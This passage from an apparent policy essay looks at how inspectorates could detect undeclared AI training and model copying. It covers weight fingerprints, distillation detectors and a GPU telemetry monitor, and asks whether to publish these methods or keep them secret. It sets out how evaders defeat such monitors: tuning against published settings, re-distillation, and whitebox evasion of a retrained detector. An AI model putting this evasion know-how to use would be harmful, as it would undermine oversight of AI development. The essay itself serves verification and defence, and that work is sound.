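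Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) gives an English account of the ministry's statement, which the state news agency dates to September 9, the day after the advisory. The ministry offered to discuss AI with the United States on equal terms and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It did not say that the six companies had never distilled US models, and it did not ask to see the evidence.

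Others put more emphasis on the missing evidence. Chen and Li wrote in the state-run Global Times that the advisory "provided no evidence" (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

Reproducible evidence would have made it harder for the ministry to say "no basis in fact". But the ministry could have kept nearly everything else in its statement, because an argument that distillation is normal does not depend on whether the six companies did it. Beijing could also find out what the companies had done more easily than Washington could, so it may not have needed persuading.

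This one case can't show what China would accept under an agreement. If both states had already promised to declare certain training runs, neither could easily defend an undeclared one as common practice, so the facts would matter more. The dispute also didn't stop the two governments from dealing with each other, since they agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents the same month.

### How outsiders found the faults in REEF

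Publishing a detection method lets other people find its mistakes before an inspectorate relies on it, whether or not a rival is open to persuasion. REEF, the older fingerprint that Tang and colleagues compared with their own method, is a good example. It scores two models by how similar their internal states are on the same prompts, and it treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that they are unrelated.

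In a separate retest, Tang and colleagues used seven models that do not descend from one another, plus a version of each that its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions. These 14 models form 7 related pairs and 84 unrelated ones. They kept REEF's original settings, with 200 questions from a public test of truthfulness and measurements at each model's eighteenth layer. The unrelated pairs all scored above 0.5 and averaged 0.718, compared with an average of 0.843 for the related pairs.

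Part of the problem was a bias in the formula, centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, the examiner makes a table of how similar the model's internal states are for every pair of prompts. CKA measures how closely the two models' tables agree. The numbers on the diagonal of each table compare a prompt with itself, so they are large for any model. If the internal states are long lists of numbers and there are few prompts, the diagonal can dominate the result and make the tables agree however different the models are.

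Tang and colleagues demonstrated this with random numbers. They generated two unrelated sets, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, and got a CKA score of 0.976. The figure is easy to check by hand. For *n* random samples of *d* numbers each, the expected score is roughly

CKA ≈ d / (d + n)

which here is 8,192 / 8,392, or 0.976. When the researchers used a corrected formula that leaves out the diagonals, the score fell to 0.001.

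The correction helped less with real models. The average score for unrelated pairs fell only to 0.646, and the average for related pairs fell to 0.801. Some scores still overlapped. For example, one small Qwen3 model scored 0.685 against an unrelated Qwen2.5 model but only 0.674 against the fine-tuned version of itself. Raising the threshold can't fix that, because any threshold that accepts the fine-tuned version also accepts the unrelated model.

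To find out why, Tang and colleagues replaced the weights of the seven original models with random numbers. Under the corrected formula, the average similarity between unrelated models was 0.46 with random weights and 0.69 with trained ones. Training evidently makes unrelated models more alike, probably because developers use similar text and give their models similar tasks. If so, REEF measures what models have learned in common as well as their ancestry.

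Tang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had a reason to look for faults, just as a rival state would. They could do the retest only because REEF's designers had published the number of prompts, the layer and the threshold. An inspectorate using REEF in secret, with a threshold of 0.5, would have found a match between any two of those 14 models.

### What outsiders made of the Pangu accusation

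A public accusation made before this sort of testing can leave people arguing over a number. This happened with the figure of 0.927 after a group calling itself HonestAGI made an accusation about Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the group's paper (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), lists six names and no institution other than HonestAGI.

The method is simple. Each layer of a language model has four matrices that control attention, the process by which the model relates words to one another. For each matrix, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of its weights, a measure of how widely they vary. This gave them four sequences for each model, each with one number per layer. They put these on a common scale and calculated how closely the two models' sequences rose and fell together. The correlations between Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928,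 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927.

The group tested the method on models of known origin. The sequences stayed almost the same in three documented cases of fine-tuning. They also remained similar when Alibaba turned one of its own models into a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The group suspected Huawei of doing the same with Qwen2.5-14B.

These tests showed that the fingerprint survives in descendants. The group had much less evidence that unrelated models score low. It compared only twelve models, which left ten for the reference set, several of them from Alibaba. Even if all ten were independent, the ranking formula could not give a p-value below 1/11, or about 9 percent. The group also reported correlations of up to 0.9 within Alibaba's Qwen family, which is uncomfortably close to 0.927.

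Huawei's AI laboratory replied a day after the accusation. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the laboratory said that it had not trained Pangu on top of another manufacturer's model, and that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The use of Ascend chips doesn't settle where the weights came from, because a developer can load another company's weights onto any suitable chip and continue training. The Decoder reported that Huawei also acknowledged that some of its code followed common open-source practice and said that it had licensed all such components properly, but this doesn't settle the origin of the weights either.

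Some Chinese commenters argued that the method's reliance on standard deviations was not enough to establish whether two models are related, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the technology site TMTPost. Later research gives their objection some support. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compares several fingerprints, including one labeled PDF. This is probably the HonestAGI method, since the group called it "parameter distribution fingerprinting". PDF gave high scores to models developed independently, while two other methods gave them scores near zero. If PDF is the HonestAGI method, a high score from it is weak evidence of copying.

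However, Wang and colleagues found the same resemblance with GhostSpec, so HonestAGI may have been right about it despite its poor evidence. Their call for further evidence still seems right. HonestAGI or someone else deleted the group's analysis from the code-sharing site GitHub, but the formula in its paper is simple enough for critics to rebuild. Other people's work can therefore make an accusation more credible in one respect and less credible in another, even after the accusers have left the argument.

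### When two teams find the same match

The US company Writer sells the model Palmyra X5 as its own and has not said whether it built Palmyra X5 from another company's model. Outsiders can query Palmyra X5 but can't download its weights, so they have to compare its answers with those of other models.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on the first token of a model's answers. The examiner repeats queries to estimate how often each model gives each possible answer, then measures the distance between two models' patterns. The distance between Palmyra X5 and a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 was 0.141, about the same as the typical distance between two halves of the data from a single model, which was 0.140.

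A second test found the same pair. *Forty Questions* (2026) compares models by their one-word answers, and on its 96 questions each of the two models was the other's closest match. This makes it much less likely that the first result came from a coding mistake or the choice of questions. But *Forty Questions* does not say that one model came from the other. It also notes that Writer bills customers for 243 input tokens when they ask Palmyra X5 a one-line question, which suggests that the service may be adding hidden text that affects the answers.

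Two teams agree on the measurement, but it is still unclear what explains it. Writer might be running Qwen3 with added instructions, it might have fine-tuned Qwen3, or there might be another explanation. A state accused on similar evidence could accept every measurement and still dispute the conclusion.

A government can judge how cautiously to treat a match from the method's error rate on models with known identities. In *One Token Is Enough*, the fingerprint had an equal error rate of 7.3 percent, meaning that at one threshold it missed 7.3 percent of true matches and accepted 7.3 percent of false ones. An inspectorate that used this threshold to compare a suspect with 100 other models should expect about seven false matches. Palmyra X5 was much closer to Qwen3 than the threshold required, so its match is stronger than the overall error rate suggests.

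The paper's 27,060 comparisons between different models appear to come from 165 sets of answers, some of them from closely related models. The total is exactly 165 × 164, which is what you get by comparing each of 165 models with every other one in both directions. As with the reference sets discussed earlier, counting pairs makes a test look larger than it is.

The method can also miss a known relationship. It correctly placed a model called Cogito closest to versions of DeepSeek, from which its developer had trained it. But it placed one of Nvidia's models closer to Qwen than to any version of Meta's Llama, although Nvidia had documented that the model descends from Llama. Heavy fine-tuning had apparently hidden the original pattern, so anyone relying on this fingerprint alone would have named the wrong family.

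*TokenPrint* (2026) tested another fingerprint on 32 models with documented relationships and found a different problem. Unrelated models had an average similarity of 0.22, and scores generally rose as the documented relationship became closer. But the group with the highest average similarity consisted of models that share no weights. Some models in the Pythia family, which researchers had trained separately on identical data, scored as high as 0.51. A match could therefore mean only that two developers used the same text, not that either had copied the other's model. Rerunning the comparison would not reveal this. The researchers could see it only because they knew how each of the 32 models was made.

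### What seismology could not settle

The history of nuclear test bans suggests that an inspectorate could publish a sound method, measure the error rates and let the rival rerun the test, and the two sides might still disagree about whether this is good enough.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Each side could use seismographs to look for the other's underground tests, but seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

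Seismologists could estimate how many suspicious tremors to expect and how often they would mistake an earthquake for a test. But no calculation could settle whether three or seven inspections was correct, because that depended on how much risk of undetected cheating the United States should accept and how much risk of spying by visiting inspectors the Soviet Union should accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty.

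Daley uses political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain how technical doubts were used for political ends. A state might have been able to muffle an underground nuclear test so that distant seismographs recorded a weaker signal. The possibility was real, but how well muffling would work depended on geology and engineering. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy and said any remaining risk was unacceptable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what a cheating state stood to lose. Part of this argument was among Americans, so even a fully cooperative rival would not have ended it.

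The same sort of argument can arise over model forensics. Thakur and Khoury's test on LLaMA-2 can guarantee only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight. One government might think that enough to justify asking questions but not imposing sanctions. Another might try to avoid being caught by demanding one in a thousand as a scientific standard, knowing that nobody can supply the 999 reference models this would require.

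The later history of test bans is more encouraging. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that went into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. They did much of this work before governments agreed on the treaty. Daley thinks AI needs similar joint work, but in much shorter cycles, because the technology changes too quickly to wait twenty years.

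### What reproducibility can buy

Rivals sometimes trust results they cannot reproduce, and reproducing a result may not persuade them. None of these cases shows a hostile government changing its position because it had repeated a test. The accused government may already know what happened, and a better demonstration would then only make its denial more embarrassing.

The accused state may also not know about the training run. A company could hide one from its own government, or an official could hide one from the ministry that signs the declarations. If the government's own experts could repeat the result, it would have a reason to investigate without relying on a foreign intelligence service. A repeatable test also helps neutral states, which have less reason than the accused to reject a sound finding. They can check the result themselves instead of choosing between two governments' statements.

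A repeatable test can't show how the inspectorate obtained model A, or whether A already existed when the rival made its declaration. It also can't determine what an agreement forbids or how certain governments must be before they act. Governments would do better to settle those two questions, the threshold and the acceptable error rate before anyone is accused, because a state that helped choose the standard will find it harder to call it unfair later.

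The rival can learn much of what it needs by testing the method on models whose history it knows, including secret ones of its own, and finding out how often the method is wrong. This does not require seeing the evidence in a particular case. Blind trials could make the results more convincing. Such testing may be the best proof an inspectorate can offer without revealing model A. But a state that has the method and plenty of models to test it on can also practice evading it.

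## Estimating how much publication helps an evader

Researchers can measure how much such practice helps. They give a test evader more and more information about a method, and record how often the method still catches the models that the evader has disguised. Four levels of knowledge are useful:

- An evader who knows nothing is aware only that somebody may examine the model.
- An evader with the general idea knows the principle of the method, but not exactly how the examiner applies it.
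- An evader with the procedure also has the code and settings, but not any secret inputs.
- An evader who knows everything can calculate the same score as the examiner, and can keep changing a model until it passes.

The value of hiding part of a method, V, is then a subtraction:

V = D(without) − D(with)

Here D(without) is the share of disguised models that the method catches when the evader lacks that part, and D(with) is the share it catches when the evader has it. If a method catches 90 percent of disguised models when evaders know only the principle and 60 percent when they also have the code, hiding the code raises the detection rate by 30 percentage points.

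The researchers should also record the burden of evasion, mainly lost quality and extra computing, because anyone can escape detection by ruining the model. On small networks, Thakur and Khoury found that lowering their lineage score to the threshold reduced the network's usefulness by 1.5 percent, and lowering it reliably below the threshold reduced usefulness by 12 percent. A company with strong competitors might refuse to accept a 12 percent loss, but a state hiding a forbidden training run might consider it small.

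Some disguises leave a model's answers unchanged, so they don't reduce its quality. Thakur and Khoury tried one on fine-tuned versions of four well-known language models. A simpler fingerprint, which compares the weights directly, lost more than 93 percent of its signal every time, while their own score changed by less than one ten-millionth. Publishing the simpler fingerprint would therefore let evaders escape it without making their models worse. Withholding Thakur and Khoury's method doesn't help against this disguise, because the method works just as well when the evader knows all about it.

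### A fingerprint tested at three levels of knowledge

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, tested a fingerprint called LLMPrint against three kinds of evader. To make the fingerprint, the examiner searches for 300 prompts for which the original model gives two words, such as the names of two animals, almost equal probability. Models derived from the original tend to favor the same word in each pair, while unrelated models do so less often.

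The method works well when nobody is trying to defeat it. With Meta's Llama-3-8B as the original model, it recognized 95.6 percent of 90 fine-tuned descendants and wrongly matched none of 373 other models, though those 373 came from only four other originals.

Hu and colleagues tested evasion only on models that the method had already detected, so detection without evasion was 100 percent by design. Detection was still 96.7 percent when the evader knew only the general idea. It fell to 16.7 percent when the evader also had the exact settings and the instruction that opens every prompt, and to zero when the evader had everything, including the pairs of words.

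Hu and colleagues call this strong robustness, but that is fair only for an evader who knows just the general idea. Knowledge of the settings and opening instruction accounted for an 80-percentage-point drop in detection, while knowledge of the word pairs and finished prompts accounted for less than 17. An inspectorate that published all of LLMPrint except its secret inputs would lose most of its ability to catch a determined evader, although other methods may depend more on their inputs.

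The result comes from one original model and probably a small sample. The percentages would fit a test on 30 models in which the method caught 29 without the evasion procedure and 5 with it. If so, the true detection rate against an evader with the procedure could be from about 6 to 35 percent. Hu and colleagues also say a real evader would be unlikely to know the opening instruction.

They do not report how much evasion reduced the models' quality. This could matter a great deal, because the few descendants of Llama-3-8B that the method missed without any evasion had lost an average of 14 percentage points on a standard knowledge test. If deliberate evasion does similar damage, few developers would want the resulting model, but if it does hardly any, publishing the procedure would make the method almost useless.

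### Five rounds between a monitor and an evader

In LLMPrint's test, the evader acted last, but in practice an inspectorate can improve its method after seeing how people evade it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) studied this over five rounds in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Their system monitors computing rather than finished weights, so the percentages don't apply to fingerprints, but they show how such a contest can develop.

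The monitor reads nine measurements from a chip about once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and uses them to judge whether the chip is training an AI model. It needs no access to the model or its data. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the evader can't falsify the readings, and preventing that would require protected hardware. Across about 1,400 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, the monitor was right 98.2 percent of the time.

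In each round, the researchers designed new ways to hide AI training from the monitor, then retrained the monitor on them. They tried 20 families of evasion strategies in total. After retraining, the monitor caught every strategy it had been trained on. To measure how well it detected unfamiliar strategies, they left each family out of the monitor's training in turn and tested the monitor on that family.

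| Round | Detection by the previous monitor | Detection after retraining, for strategies left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, evader can examine the monitor | 6–100% | 43–87% |

In the first four rounds, the average detection rate for unfamiliar strategies was 95.2 percent. It makes the monitor look safer than it is, because evaders don't choose strategies at random. One of the 18 strategy families escaped detection 41 percent of the time. An evader who knew nothing about the monitor would have to be lucky to pick that family, but one who had a copy of the monitor could try all 18 and use the one that escaped most often.

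In round 5, the evader could examine the inner workings of the monitor from round 4, and escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining, the monitor caught an average of 87.4 percent of one unfamiliar family and 42.6 percent of the other. The lower figure comes from only three variants and concerns a light form of fine-tuning that changes a small share of the weights, not the training of a large new model.

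Rahman and Tajdari compare the fifth round to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the monitor. But the evader had stolen an old version and never saw the retrained one. If an inspectorate published every update, the evader could start again each time, and detection might fall back toward the figures in the middle column. Rahman and Tajdari say more rounds are needed to find out whether the monitor would gradually become harder to beat or an evader with full access would always win.

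They don't yet know how much evasion costs an informed evader either, but there is a physical reason to expect it to be expensive. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. An evader can spread that work out over time or do less of it, but can't train a model without it. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the delay would make evasion uneconomic for the largest models.

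Evading one measurement can also make an evader easier to detect with another. On a desktop computer, four families of strategies that misled the chip's sensors made the rest of the machine draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. A meter at the wall socket would show the difference. Publishing one method may therefore do less harm if the evader must defeat a second method at the same time.

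An inspectorate that examines finished weights has an advantage over this monitor because it can test them again years later with a better method. A state that has released an open-weight model cannot alter the copies that other people have downloaded, so to stay undetected it also has to defeat methods invented after the release.

### Why re-distillation limits the value of secrecy

An evader can defeat a lineage test without knowing how it works. A distilled student inherits none of its teacher's weights, so a state that wants to hide its use of model A can distill A and release the student. The test will then find no match, whether or not the inspectorate has published the method.

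This puts a ceiling on what secrecy can be worth. Suppose that defeating the lineage test directly costs the evader *s* while the method is secret and *p* once it is public, and that re-distillation costs *r*. A sensible evader takes the cheaper route, so publication saves the evader:

min(s, r) − min(p, r)

If *s* is 100, *p* is 2 and *r* is 10, publication saves the evader 8, not 98, because without it the evader would have chosen the option that costs 10. If defeating the published test costs 20 instead of 2, publication saves nothing. The cost *r* is hard to estimate. It covers collecting the teacher's answers and training a new model on them, and it depends on how much of the teacher's ability the evader wants to keep.

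A reliable distillation detector would raise *r*, because the evader would have to distill the model in a way the detector missed. It would also raise the maximum value of secrecy, because the evader would no longer have such a cheap alternative.

The detector built by Shi and colleagues shows that detection still needs much improvement. Given a student and a list of possible teachers, it picks the most likely teacher. With 100 test inputs, it was right 87 to 89 percent of the time when choosing among four small image classifiers, and 75 to 79 percent when choosing among three trained on a larger collection of images. Random guessing would be right 25 and 33 percent of the time, respectively. In another test, with three possible teachers to choose from, it identified the teacher of each of ten public image generators.

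But the detector always picks a teacher from its list, even if the real teacher is not on it or the model never had one. An inspectorate needs to know whether one particular model was the teacher of another. Shi and colleagues tested this yes-or-no question on 30 pairs of image generators and got 86 percent right with 50 test inputs, but only 80 percent with 100. Twenty of the pairs were unrelated, so answering "no" every time would have scored 67 percent.

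The detector can also fail when the student learned only a little from its teacher. The students in these tests were made with ordinary distillation methods, and nobody had tried to disguise them. Shi and colleagues leave language models for future work, and the watermark test of Chang and colleagues covers them only if the teacher's developer marked its output in advance. Publishing a distillation detector might help evaders more than publishing a lineage test, but these experiments can't show by how much.

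### Swire's model of when disclosure helps security

People who work in computer security like to say that there is no security through obscurity, because outsiders find flaws in a public system and the owners can then fix them. Military planners prefer the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". In 2004 the American law professor Peter Swire proposed a model to explain when each is right. According to a summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the answer depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The two can vary separately, which gives four cases:

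| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: disclosure makes little difference | Open source: disclose |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

Forensic methods don't all belong in the same category. Thakur and Khoury's test is close to open source, because publishing a description would let outsiders check its reference set and would give evaders little help, at least with the disguises the researchers tried. The settings of LLMPrint seem closer to information sharing, because they would help evaders a great deal, but other inspectorates would need them to run the same test.

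Swire also argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first intruder may fall in, but others will hear about it and walk around. The example fits software better than it fits a military base, because attackers can probe software repeatedly with little effort and tell one another what they find.

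An intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning where it is, so Swire thought that secrecy remained useful for surveillance, even in computing. Similarly, an evader sees nothing when an inspectorate downloads an open-weight model and tests it in private. But evaders learn from each accusation which disguise failed, and a long silence after a release may suggest that another one worked.

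The model requires estimating how much attackers learn each time. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack objected that this is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that it was often hard, but called surveillance the one clear case for protecting sources and methods.

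Swire's model leaves out one of the main benefits of disclosure, which is that it helps an inspectorate convince others that undeclared training took place. The defenders in his model want to keep attackers out and don't have to convince anyone that an attack happened. He warns in the 2001 draft that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, since they face no market test. An inspectorate's own view that its method must stay secret therefore deserves some suspicion.

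### When hiding the rule makes decisions worse

Hiding a decision rule can cause mistakes even if the secret never leaks. Strategic classification is the study of how to judge people who change their behavior to get a better verdict. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a bank that decides who gets a loan. The bank expects applicants to tailor their applications to its rule, so it sets a higher approval threshold than it otherwise would. If the rule is public, creditworthy applicants near the threshold know what to change. If it is secret, they have to guess it from their friends' results, and some guess wrong and are turned down.

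Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the bank's error rate with a secret rule minus its error rate with the same rule made public. If the price is positive, the bank would make better decisions by publishing. It can be written as:

price of opacity = H − C

H is the share of applicants the bank would judge correctly with a public rule but misjudges because of secrecy, and C is the share it would misjudge with a public rule but judges correctly because of secrecy. Secrecy can correct only the mistakes the bank would have made with a public rule, so C can't be larger than the public rule's error rate. If a public rule is wrong about 5 percent of applicants and secrecy changes the verdict on more than 10 percent, H must be more than 5 percent, and secrecy does more harm than good.

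The researchers tested this on 20,222 loan applications from the American lending site Prosper, with simulated applicants who adjusted their applications. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, and still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Small errors in what applicants believed about the rule left many of them just below the threshold.

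This is a weak argument for publishing a forensic method, because secrecy catches different people in the two cases. In the bank's case, whenever secrecy changes a verdict, it turns an approval into a rejection, which is a mistake only if the applicant is creditworthy. Honest developers have little reason to disguise their models, so the developers caught by an inspectorate's secrecy should mostly be guilty. The price of opacity would then be negative, meaning that secrecy improves the verdicts. Ghalme and colleagues found that it can be negative for loans too.

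Their work does contain a useful warning for an inspectorate. A bank that hides its rule no longer knows what applicants think the rule is, so it can't predict what they will do. An inspectorate with a secret method also doesn't know what has leaked or what evaders have guessed. It may spend years preparing for evaders who know much less about the method than the ones it actually faces.

Out-of-date beliefs can cause similar trouble. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of old ones. In some cases, the guaranteed limit on the decision-maker's mistakes becomes 1/(1 − γ) times as high, where γ measures how much weight people give to the past, so a γ of 0.9 makes the limit ten times as high. This is a worst case, but it suggests that frequently changing a secret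 method would not always improve its results.

### A break-even calculation

An inspectorate achieves something only if it detects a violation and the governments that matter accept the finding. Multiplying the chances of these two things gives a simple rule. Publication pays if:

D(public) × A(public) > D(secret) × A(secret)

D is the chance of detecting a violation, and A is the chance that governments accept the finding. Publication will usually lower D, so it has to raise A by a larger factor to be worthwhile.

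The telemetry experiment provides example figures. If detection falls from 0.95 with a secret method to 0.87 after publication, acceptance must rise by a factor of 0.95/0.87, or about 1.1, to compensate. If detection falls to 0.43, acceptance must rise about 2.2-fold, so governments that would have accepted 30 percent of findings would need to accept 66 percent.

A secret method may also leak. If the chance of a leak is *q*, and a leak helps evaders as much as publication would, the average detection rate with a secret method is:

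(1 − q) × D(secret) + q × D(public)

If there is an even chance of a leak, the expected value is 0.69, the average of 0.95 and 0.43. Acceptance then has to rise only 1.6-fold for publication to be worthwhile, because the inspectorate might have lost the secret anyway.

Acceptance can't exceed 100 percent, so there is also a point beyond which publication cannot be worthwhile. The last column of the table shows that point. The final two rows use the LLMPrint results for an evader who has the general idea and one who also has the procedure.

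| Detection if secret | Detection if public | Chance of a leak | Acceptance must rise by a factor of | Publication can't pay if acceptance is already above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0 | 1.1 | 92% |
| 0.95 | 0.43 | 0 | 2.2 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 0.43 | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.967 | 0.167 | 0 | 5.8 | 17% |
| 0.967 | 0.167 | 50% | 3.4 | 29% |

All these inputs are illustrative. The 0.95 is an average over strategies, including some the researchers designed to exploit weaknesses in the monitor, so it is not the detection rate for an evader who knows nothing. The 0.43 and 0.87 come from a monitor that the researchers had retrained after the evader studied it. Nobody has measured acceptance, and it may differ between governments.

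The calculation also assumes that every evader takes advantage of publication. Some won't have the skill, and others won't accept the loss of quality. If only half of them adapt, detection after publication is 0.69 instead of 0.43, and acceptance has to rise by a factor of about 1.4, even if the secret would never have leaked.

The two detection rates also leave out deterrence. A state that expects the inspectorate to catch it may never start the forbidden training run, and neither rate would include that success. Publishing a strong method could deter more states by showing that it works, while publishing a weak one could encourage them. One state's decision may also affect others. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) models a defender who can't be sure who attacked. In the model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them do, because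 the defender tends to suspect the aggressive one, which lowers the risk for the others.

The rule also leaves out the harm done by false accusations. Suppose that one model in 100 has a hidden violation and that the method wrongly matches 1 percent of the models without one. At a detection rate of 0.95, about half of all accusations would be false. If evaders learn enough to reduce the detection rate to 0.43, the number of false accusations stays the same while the number of correct ones falls, so about 70 percent would be false. But outsiders who examine a published method may find the faults that cause false matches, as Tang and colleagues did with REEF. If their corrections reduced the false-match rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, only about 19 percent of accusations would be false, even at a detection rate of 0.43.

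## Publishing the method and keeping only the test inputs secret

An inspectorate could publish the procedure, code, settings and threshold, keep only the probe set secret, and draw a new probe set for each examination. The aim would be to gain most of the trust that publication brings while losing little ability to detect undeclared training. Cryptographers have long taken this approach, following the principle that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883.

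Kerckhoffs's principle is mostly practical. Many people have to know a design, and replacing it can take years, but a few people can change a key overnight. If the probe set serves as the key and leaks, the inspectorate has to replace 200 prompts instead of its whole method.

The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because knowing one key to a good cipher doesn't help anyone guess another, whereas two probe sets measure the same model. An evader who hides a resemblance on one set may therefore hide it on the other too. In the test of LLMPrint, evaders who knew the procedure but had to make up their own inputs still escaped detection five times out of six. Secret inputs protect a method only if disguises that work on the evader's prompts fail on the inspectorate's, and researchers have to test this separately for each method.

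### Assuming that the evader has the detector

Rahman and Tajdari say that an evader with a copy of their chip monitor would be a disaster for governance. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues for assuming by default that evaders have a copy of the detector. States that distrust each other will each want to inspect it, so a rival would receive it as a condition of the agreement and would not need to steal it. By that standard, the monitor's most important result is its performance in the last round of the experiment, when detection fell as low as 43 percent, rather than its overall accuracy of 98 percent.

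The post suggests two substitutes for a secret detector. One is to rely on physical signals, because faking them to hide a training run would waste computation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes this approach with the electric current a chip draws. The other is to publish the metrics and algorithm, but choose the measurement times and samples at random, keep them secret, and make them easy to replace.

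Only the second substitute fully applies to finished weights. Someone who disguises a file must do extra training and may lose some quality, but does not have to hide months of power use. Model forensics must therefore rely more on random draws. The post's author also concedes that high costs will not stop an actor with non-economic motives, who can pay and wait. A state determined to hide a forbidden training run might accept a worse model for the same reason.

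The argument for publishing the method is strongest for an inspectorate created by an agreement. An intelligence service that downloads an open-weight model needs nobody's permission and does not have to share its detector. It should still plan for a fully informed evader, because secrets leak, but it may reasonably keep using a method that catches only less informed ones. If it later wants other governments to believe a finding, they will demand the same openness from it as from the inspectorate.

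### An evader who knows everything except the prompts

Tang and colleagues tested this arrangement on TrFP, their method of comparing how models' internal states change from layer to layer. They used two original models, a Falcon3 model with 7 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion. The evader knew the whole procedure but not the examiner's 200 private prompts, which came from a public collection about toxic language. The evader practiced on 200 substitute prompts from a public test of truthfulness.

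The researchers trained disguised versions of both models for 1,000 steps at three strengths of evasion, plus a control version without evasion, and measured the results every 100 steps. On the evader's own prompts, similarity to the original model quickly fell toward −1, the lowest possible score, but on the private prompts it stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout.

Stronger evasion lowered the private score only a little further and increasingly damaged the model's performance. With the Falcon3 model, going from the second-highest strength to the highest barely changed the private score but substantially reduced performance.

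In the test, TrFP would have caught both disguised models with the private prompt set and cleared both with the evader's prompts, so the private set would have become useless if the evader had obtained it.

This is encouraging, but two models are a small sample. If the method caught only 22 percent of such disguises, it would still catch two out of two about one time in twenty. Both models were much smaller than those an agreement would probably cover, and the researchers tried only one approach to evasion. A state could spend far longer than 1,000 steps and try several approaches. Tang and colleagues say that stronger attacks and a wider range of model designs still need study. The method also needs access to the model's internal states, so it can't test a model that the examiner can only query.

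The choice of prompts may also have helped the examiner. The evader practiced on questions about truthfulness, while the examiner used text about toxicity. An evader who guessed the right subject might have done better, so an inspectorate should not take all its prompts from one well-known collection.

Methods that use only a model's answers look much weaker. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) evaded nine of ten such schemes at rates of 94 to 100 percent and the tenth at 65 percent, even though the random part of each scheme was secret. Their evader runs the model on its own servers and can interfere with the answers during the test, which isn't possible when the inspectorate has downloaded the model file.

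### Letting the rival choose its own prompts

A rival state can check a finding without the inspectorate's prompts by choosing 200 of its own and running the published code on models A and B. If B descends from A, the new score should also be well above the threshold. This is a better check than rerunning the test with the same prompts, because it also shows whether the inspectorate picked unusual prompts that make unrelated models look alike.

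The two scores will differ slightly by chance. For prompts drawn at random from the same source, the typical difference is roughly

s × √(2 / N)

where N is the number of prompts in each set and s is the standard deviation of the similarity from one prompt to the next. If s is 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, and each set has 200 prompts, the typical difference is 0.03. Scores of 0.85 and 0.81 would then agree well enough, but 0.85 and 0.55 would need an explanation. The two sides should settle in advance how large a difference they will accept. They should also draw from similar text, since TrFP scores vary with the subject.

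The rival needs model A to do any of this, but the inspectorate may not want to hand it over. The rival could instead send its prompts to the inspectorate and ask for A's fingerprint. With 200 prompts, a TrFP fingerprint is only about 0.07 megabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.14 megabytes for one with a trillion.

But this would not convince a suspicious rival. The inspectorate could run the prompts on B, alter the numbers slightly and present them as A's fingerprint. A published commitment to the file for A would not prevent this, because the rival could not see which file the inspectorate had used. Someone both sides trust would have to run A or watch the inspectorate do it.

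The rival could also cheat. If it disguised B, it may know which prompts the disguise works best on and choose those. So neither side should have sole control over the prompts in a test meant to settle a dispute.

### Drawing the prompts together

Two parties who distrust each other can still make a random choice together. In 1981 the computer scientist Manuel Blum described how they could toss a coin by telephone, and the same idea works for choosing prompts. The two sides first agree on the files to test, the code, the threshold, a large collection of text, and a program that uses a number to select prompts from that collection. They then take the following steps:

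1. The inspectorate secretly picks a random number, r₁, and the rival secretly picks another, r₂.
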